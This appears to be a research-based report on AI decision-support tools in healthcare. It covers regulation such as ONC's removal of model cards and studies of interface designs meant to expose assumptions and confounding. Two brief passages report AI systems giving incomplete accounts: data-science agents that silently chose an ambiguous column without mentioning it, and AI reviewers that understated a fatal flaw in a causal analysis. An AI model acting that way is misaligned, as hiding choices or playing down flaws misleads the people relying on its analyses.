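The exemption doesn't cover tools for patients. The FDA treats software that gives them recommendations as a device, although it leaves some low-risk products alone under other policies. The hospital manager's question about phone calls is probably outside these rules, because it concerns a programme rather than an individual's diagnosis or treatment. A wrong answer could affect a thousand patients without giving any medical regulator a reason to look at it.

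### Disclosure rules about to disappear

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies health-record software. In January 2024, ONC published a rule that revised its requirements for decision support, partly to give clinicians consistent basic information about the algorithms they use. The rule could reach widely because certified software supports more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

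Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about it. These include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is intended for, its known risks, the data behind it and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). People often call this set of facts a model card.

ONC finalised a rule on 26 October 2026 that removes the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The proposal would have dropped 34. Most of the changes take effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, and a few on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health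 Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

When it proposed the change, the agency argued that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful, and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first argument has some force. A busy doctor won't read 31 facts about a risk score, and a card can list only the risks its developer knows about, so it might not have mentioned asthma. But less than two years is a short time to demonstrate a benefit. The cards were also available to people with more time, such as the staff who choose a hospital's software. A buyer who learned that a score predicted cost, or that its developer had defined sepsis by billing codes, would have known what to ask next.

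Once the rule takes effect, a tool that qualifies for the FDA's exemption will need neither a device review nor a model card. Its developer will still have reason to describe the data and testing, because the exemption depends on doctors being able to review the advice. Hospitals can write the 31 questions into their contracts, or test a tool on their own patients as Michigan did. Wong and colleagues recommend such testing for every hospital that adopts Epic's model, and note that health systems commonly install these tools without it.

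## Interface designs that bring assumptions into view

A model card describes a tool in general, but the hospital manager needs to know what could be wrong with one particular answer. Researchers have tried various ways to show such problems on the screen or catch them in the underlying software. More of these designs help with uncertainty and extrapolation than with confounding, which was the fault in the answer about phone calls.

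### Disclaimers, highlighting and separate warnings

The cheapest remedy is a standard sentence under every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one on 400 people, who answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. For another, coloured highlighting marked words that the model had been less sure of choosing. A third group got the reasoning without the final answer and had to work that out. These are the LSAT results for people whose first answer differed from the advice:

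| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer each mostly made people more sceptical of all advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = 0.04). That is weak evidence given that three designs were tested, and no design improved the balance for the jars. A disclaimer is easy to add, but it doesn't identify any assumption, so it wouldn't prompt the manager to ask how the nurses chose their patients.

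Highlighting also lowered people's ratings of the advice, and it is poorly suited to exposing assumptions because it shows where the model might have chosen a different word. A model could assign very high probability to the words "cut" and "6.4" in a sentence based on a confounded comparison.

A better signal comes from outside the language model. Ordinary code can calculate the margin of error, or check whether a case resembles the data, and put the result above the prose, where the language model can't soften it. The evidence that people use such signals is mixed. Warnings about unusual cases clearly helped in the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues. But in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence whenever it was low made no significant difference. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also lists showing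 an AI's uncertainty among the measures with no effect. One possible reason is that a percentage doesn't suggest what to do next, while a warning like "this apartment has an unusual layout" does. Neither kind of signal reveals confounding, since a confounded estimate can have a narrow margin of error and come from typical patients.

Some systems go further and withhold doubtful answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. The advice was always sound and the AI stayed silent at random, so any difference in acceptance was a reaction to the silences themselves. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI was sometimes silent. Others tended to accept less.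 A manager with little statistical training might therefore respond to a system that withholds doubtful answers by ignoring the good answers it does give.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people before they can accept an answer automatically. *To Trust or to Think* compared three versions: people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. The simulated AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the questions. These are the results for identifying that source:

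| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, so people must have answered fewer questions correctly when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing is a good choice if following a wrong answer from the AI does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

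In this experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to choose a design. The benefit of forcing was also uneven, with no significant improvement among people who don't particularly enjoy demanding thinking.

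Later results vary. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Forcing designs give people a chance to use what they already know, which may not be enough. If a front end first asked the hospital manager to estimate the effect of the calls, the manager would probably make the same mistake as the software.

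### Asking about assumptions

Asking reviewers a more specific question might help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as a report on customers' reviews of an app. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed.

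People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work least often. They differed significantly from people given the what-if prompt, but not from those given no prompt. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumption prompt instead roughly halved the odds of a correct judgement. Faulty drafts were also easier to judge than sound ones in that analysis, again the reverse of the raw results, so the outcome may have been coded backwards. Either way, these results are not firm evidence that the prompt works. Participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful.

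The software can also list its assumptions and let people change them. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) built two such tools and compared them with an ordinary chat interface in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. The 18 participants were regular data analysts, and the AI could not solve any task without help. People felt more in control with the lists and found checking easier, but they were no more successful or faster. The experimenter gave up to two hints per task, which may have hidden a difference in success.

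An interface can also ask the user a question before running anything. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) took well-defined prediction tasks and made them ambiguous. In one, the request to predict the number of bicycles hired became a request to predict "value", and the data contained two plausible columns named val_1 and val_2. Five AI agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of such tasks. Guessing would produce an error rate of about half, but it is worrying that none of the agents mentioned having made a choice.

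Letting the agents ask one question recovered much of the lost performance, but they were bad at choosing when to ask. They asked even on clear tasks when the instructions encouraged questions, and didn't ask on ambiguous ones when the instructions discouraged them. The replies also came from a language model that had access to the right column, whereas a real manager may not know whether "readmission" should mean within a week or within three months.

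A front end could avoid the timing problem by always asking a fixed question when a request is about causes. The question should ask for a fact the manager can find out, such as "How did the nurses choose whom to phone?", because a manager might simply click yes if asked "Do you accept that the two groups were comparable?" The manager would have to call the ward, but the answer could reveal a confounder that isn't in the records, which hardly any other design can do.

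### Recording and checking each step

Software can catch some errors without human judgement. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, software that makes an agent declare the inputs and settings of each operation, records what happens, and rejects operations that conflict with the data. In one task, an agent without RADAR had to put two top-five lists side by side but didn't specify which rows belonged together, so it produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. When RADAR blocked the same step, the agent matched the rows by rank.

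RADAR's checks depend on how much of the data it has. If an agent filters for "United States" and the complete list of countries contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the filter. If RADAR has only a preview of the column, it allows the filter, because "United States" might appear further down.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that already reviews its own work, on 1,054 tasks. RADAR produced 289 silent errors, meaning wrong results that looked normal, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. It also failed to deliver an answer only 24 times, compared with 84, because agents usually fixed problems once they were detected. Running RADAR on one set of 104 tasks cost $1.16, compared with $6.38 for the most accurate rival.

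With RADAR, errors in combining and reshaping data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers, but errors in choosing the data or its scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR leaves the language model to interpret the question. It could catch a merge that loses half the hospital's patients, but it would pass every step of the misleading comparison between phoned and unphoned patients. The tests measured benchmark scores and did not examine whether people noticed more errors.

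### Auditing causal claims

A second pass through the draft could catch the phone-call error by checking what supports each causal claim. "Calls cut readmissions" would need a randomised comparison or a stated argument that the groups were alike. If it had neither, the second pass would send the claim back for rewriting or add the missing assumption. Language models can do at least part of this when asked, since a one-line request restored most of the missing caution in Okumura's experiment.

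A model checking its own work may miss whatever it missed the first time. Suppose a model overlooks an important confounder in 40% of its answers. An independent checker with the same failure rate would leave the error in 16% of answers (0.4 × 0.4), while a checker that misses the same confounders as the model would leave it in all 40%.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a milder case of the problem. The paper's AI system compared rural and urban people before and after a Chinese rural health insurance scheme began, to estimate whether the scheme had reduced inflammation in patients. A fixed statistical test showed that the two groups had been on different trends beforehand, which ruled out the comparison. The AI reviewers understated this result and suggested that restricting the sample might repair the analysis. They treated the flaw as fatal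 only after several rounds, and a person then refused to approve the study.

It therefore helps to give the auditor something other than the model's prose, such as the code and the results of fixed tests. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which reanalysed 324 papers, no agent checks its own work, and a script checks the files after each step. All the agents run on two Claude models, though, so separate agents could still share tendencies. Balaji and colleagues use an auditor that tries to refute each finding and counts it as refuted unless the evidence supports it. This default is stricter, but would probably raise more false alarms. An audit takes little computing and directly targets confounding, but it can only raise the possibility of a confounder that nobody recorded, not confirm it.

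### Fixed points where a person decides

The insurance study stopped because the system required a person's approval. HLER, the system that Zhu and colleagues tested, lets a language model suggest questions, criticise methods and draft text, while fixed code prepares the data and calculates the estimates. A researcher has to approve the question, then the method for establishing a cause, and finally the report. The researcher approves the method before seeing the final estimates, so a welcome result can't influence that decision.

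The team ran HLER 100 times on four datasets, and ran a version without these restrictions another 100 times. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of runs with a critical failure was 16% with HLER and 72% without it. A smaller experiment, with 20 runs in each cell, separated the two main features:

| Share of runs that failed | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data | 20% | 35% |
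| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

The fall from 72% to 16% exaggerates how much the analyses themselves improved. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the researcher refused to approve a flawed study, and the unrestricted version had no way to stop. Expert reviewers found that 35% of the HLER runs lacked a credible basis for a causal claim, about half the 69% for the unrestricted runs. Stopping a bad analysis is still useful, because a manager is better off with no answer than with a wrong one.

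Of these designs, human approval has the best evidence on causal errors, but it is the most expensive because it needs someone who can recognise a bad comparison. This approval resembles the "effective challenge" that bank regulators ask for. The experiment did not record how long the researchers spent on each decision or whether others would have agreed with them. A hospital manager clicking "approve" three times would be a much weaker safeguard. A hospital could reserve expert approval for causal questions that affect a budget and let routine counts through without it.

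### Showing several analyses

An interface can also show how the answer changes under other defensible choices. Gao and Xiao re-examined ten studies, and every alternative analysis that overturned a conclusion had passed an independent validity check, so readers of the original papers could not have dismissed it as a mistake.

The usual display is a specification curve. Miao and colleagues draw one for their 4,392 analyses of immigration and welfare, with the estimates in order of size above a grid showing which choices produced each one. This display suits researchers better than managers. Balaji and colleagues describe a simpler format, in which readers change a choice within a report and the text and figures update.

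Either format makes it easy to pick the analysis with the most convenient result. Balaji and colleagues' viewer therefore shows where analyses differ but not how each choice affects the result. In the finance project, an agent sets the list of alternatives before any agent estimates one. Listing the choices may also not explain why results differ. Balaji and colleagues report that, in the study of human teams working on immigration, the choices researchers could identify accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in results.

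An interface that shows several analyses can also mislead by including bad ones. If the hospital's front end showed an effect of 6.4 points without adjusting for risk and zero after adjusting, a manager might average the two and assume about 3. But once the risk grades are available, the unadjusted figure is not a reasonable alternative. Several analyses can show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, but they can't rule out confounding, because all of them may lack the same variable. All this evidence is about analyses, so it doesn't show how managers respond to a range of answers, which could make them more cautious or give them an excuse to choose the answer they prefer.

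### A better answer for the hospital manager

Suppose the hospital's records include the risk grades, and most of the 2,000 patients were elderly people with heart failure. A good front end might reply:

> These records don't show that phone calls from nurses reduce readmissions. Readmission rates were 11.2% with a call and 17.6% without, but nurses mostly phoned low-risk patients. Among patients with the same risk grade, the estimated difference is zero, give or take 3.4 percentage points. This estimate assumes that phoned and unphoned patients with the same grade were otherwise alike. How did the nurses choose whom to phone? Most patients were elderly and had heart failure, so the result may not hold for others. The figures also leave out readmissions to other hospitals. Phoning a random half of patients for a few months would be a better test.

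Ordinary code should supply the numbers and the note about which patients the data cover. The reply doesn't recommend ending the programme, because the data are consistent with a drop of 3.4 points, which might be just enough to pay for the calls. It also leaves out the E-value, which is easy to misread. If the hospital had no risk grades, the front end couldn't report the adjusted figure, and the question about the nurses would have to come first.

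This wording is untested. It combines features that researchers have mostly studied separately. Managers might read only the first sentence, so that sentence has to contain the conclusion.

### Do people ignore repeated warnings?

The main objection to these designs is that people stop noticing a warning they see every day. Bo and colleagues raise this objection about their own disclaimer, which each participant saw only four times. The food experiment took about 15 minutes. Such short sessions can't show what a manager will do after six months.

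Some evidence suggests that people tire of advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the AI's advice as the session went on, even though all of it was sound. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes stayed silent. The team also cites research in which receiving many computer recommendations made clinicians less likely to accept them, and a study of three radiology departments, two of which came to disregard their AI tools. Growing tired of weighing recommendations isn't quite the same as ignoring a caveat, but the effort involved is similar.

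A warning on every answer also doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. Suppose 50 of a front end's 1,000 answers are wrong. If every answer carries a warning, only one warning in 20 is on a wrong answer. If the software flags only 100 answers, including 30 of the wrong ones, the share rises to nearly one in three. But the other 20 wrong answers now have no warning, and people may take that as approval. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical answers, people agreed slightly more often with unhedged answers when other answers had impersonal hedges than when no answers were hedged, though the difference could be due to chance.

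Software can also adjust when it interrupts users based on how much they trust it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that making people stop and consider the advice only when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their decisions. A workplace system would need some way to estimate trust, perhaps from how quickly someone accepts answers.

Almost any causal answer from ordinary records could be confounded, so a general warning about confounding would appear every time. A front end can leave the warning off simple counts, where it doesn't apply, and state the particular problem for causal questions. A statement such as "Nurses mostly phoned low-risk patients" gives a manager new information about the answer, so they have more reason to read it than another reminder that correlation is not causation.

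### What the EU's AI Act asks of an interface

The EU's AI Act covers transparency in Article 13 and human oversight in Article 14. Of Article 14's requirements for high-risk systems, the ability to reject an answer is the easiest to provide, because it only takes a button. Making overseers aware of automation bias is harder and probably not enough. In Skitka's flight simulation, explaining automation errors to students only partly protected them from it.

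Correct interpretation is the hardest requirement to meet. A front end could show the hospital manager a warning about automation bias and a reject button, and still present the confounded 6.4 points as an effect. A company could test whether managers notice by mixing confounded answers with sound ones, much as Qazi and colleagues planted errors in medical advice.
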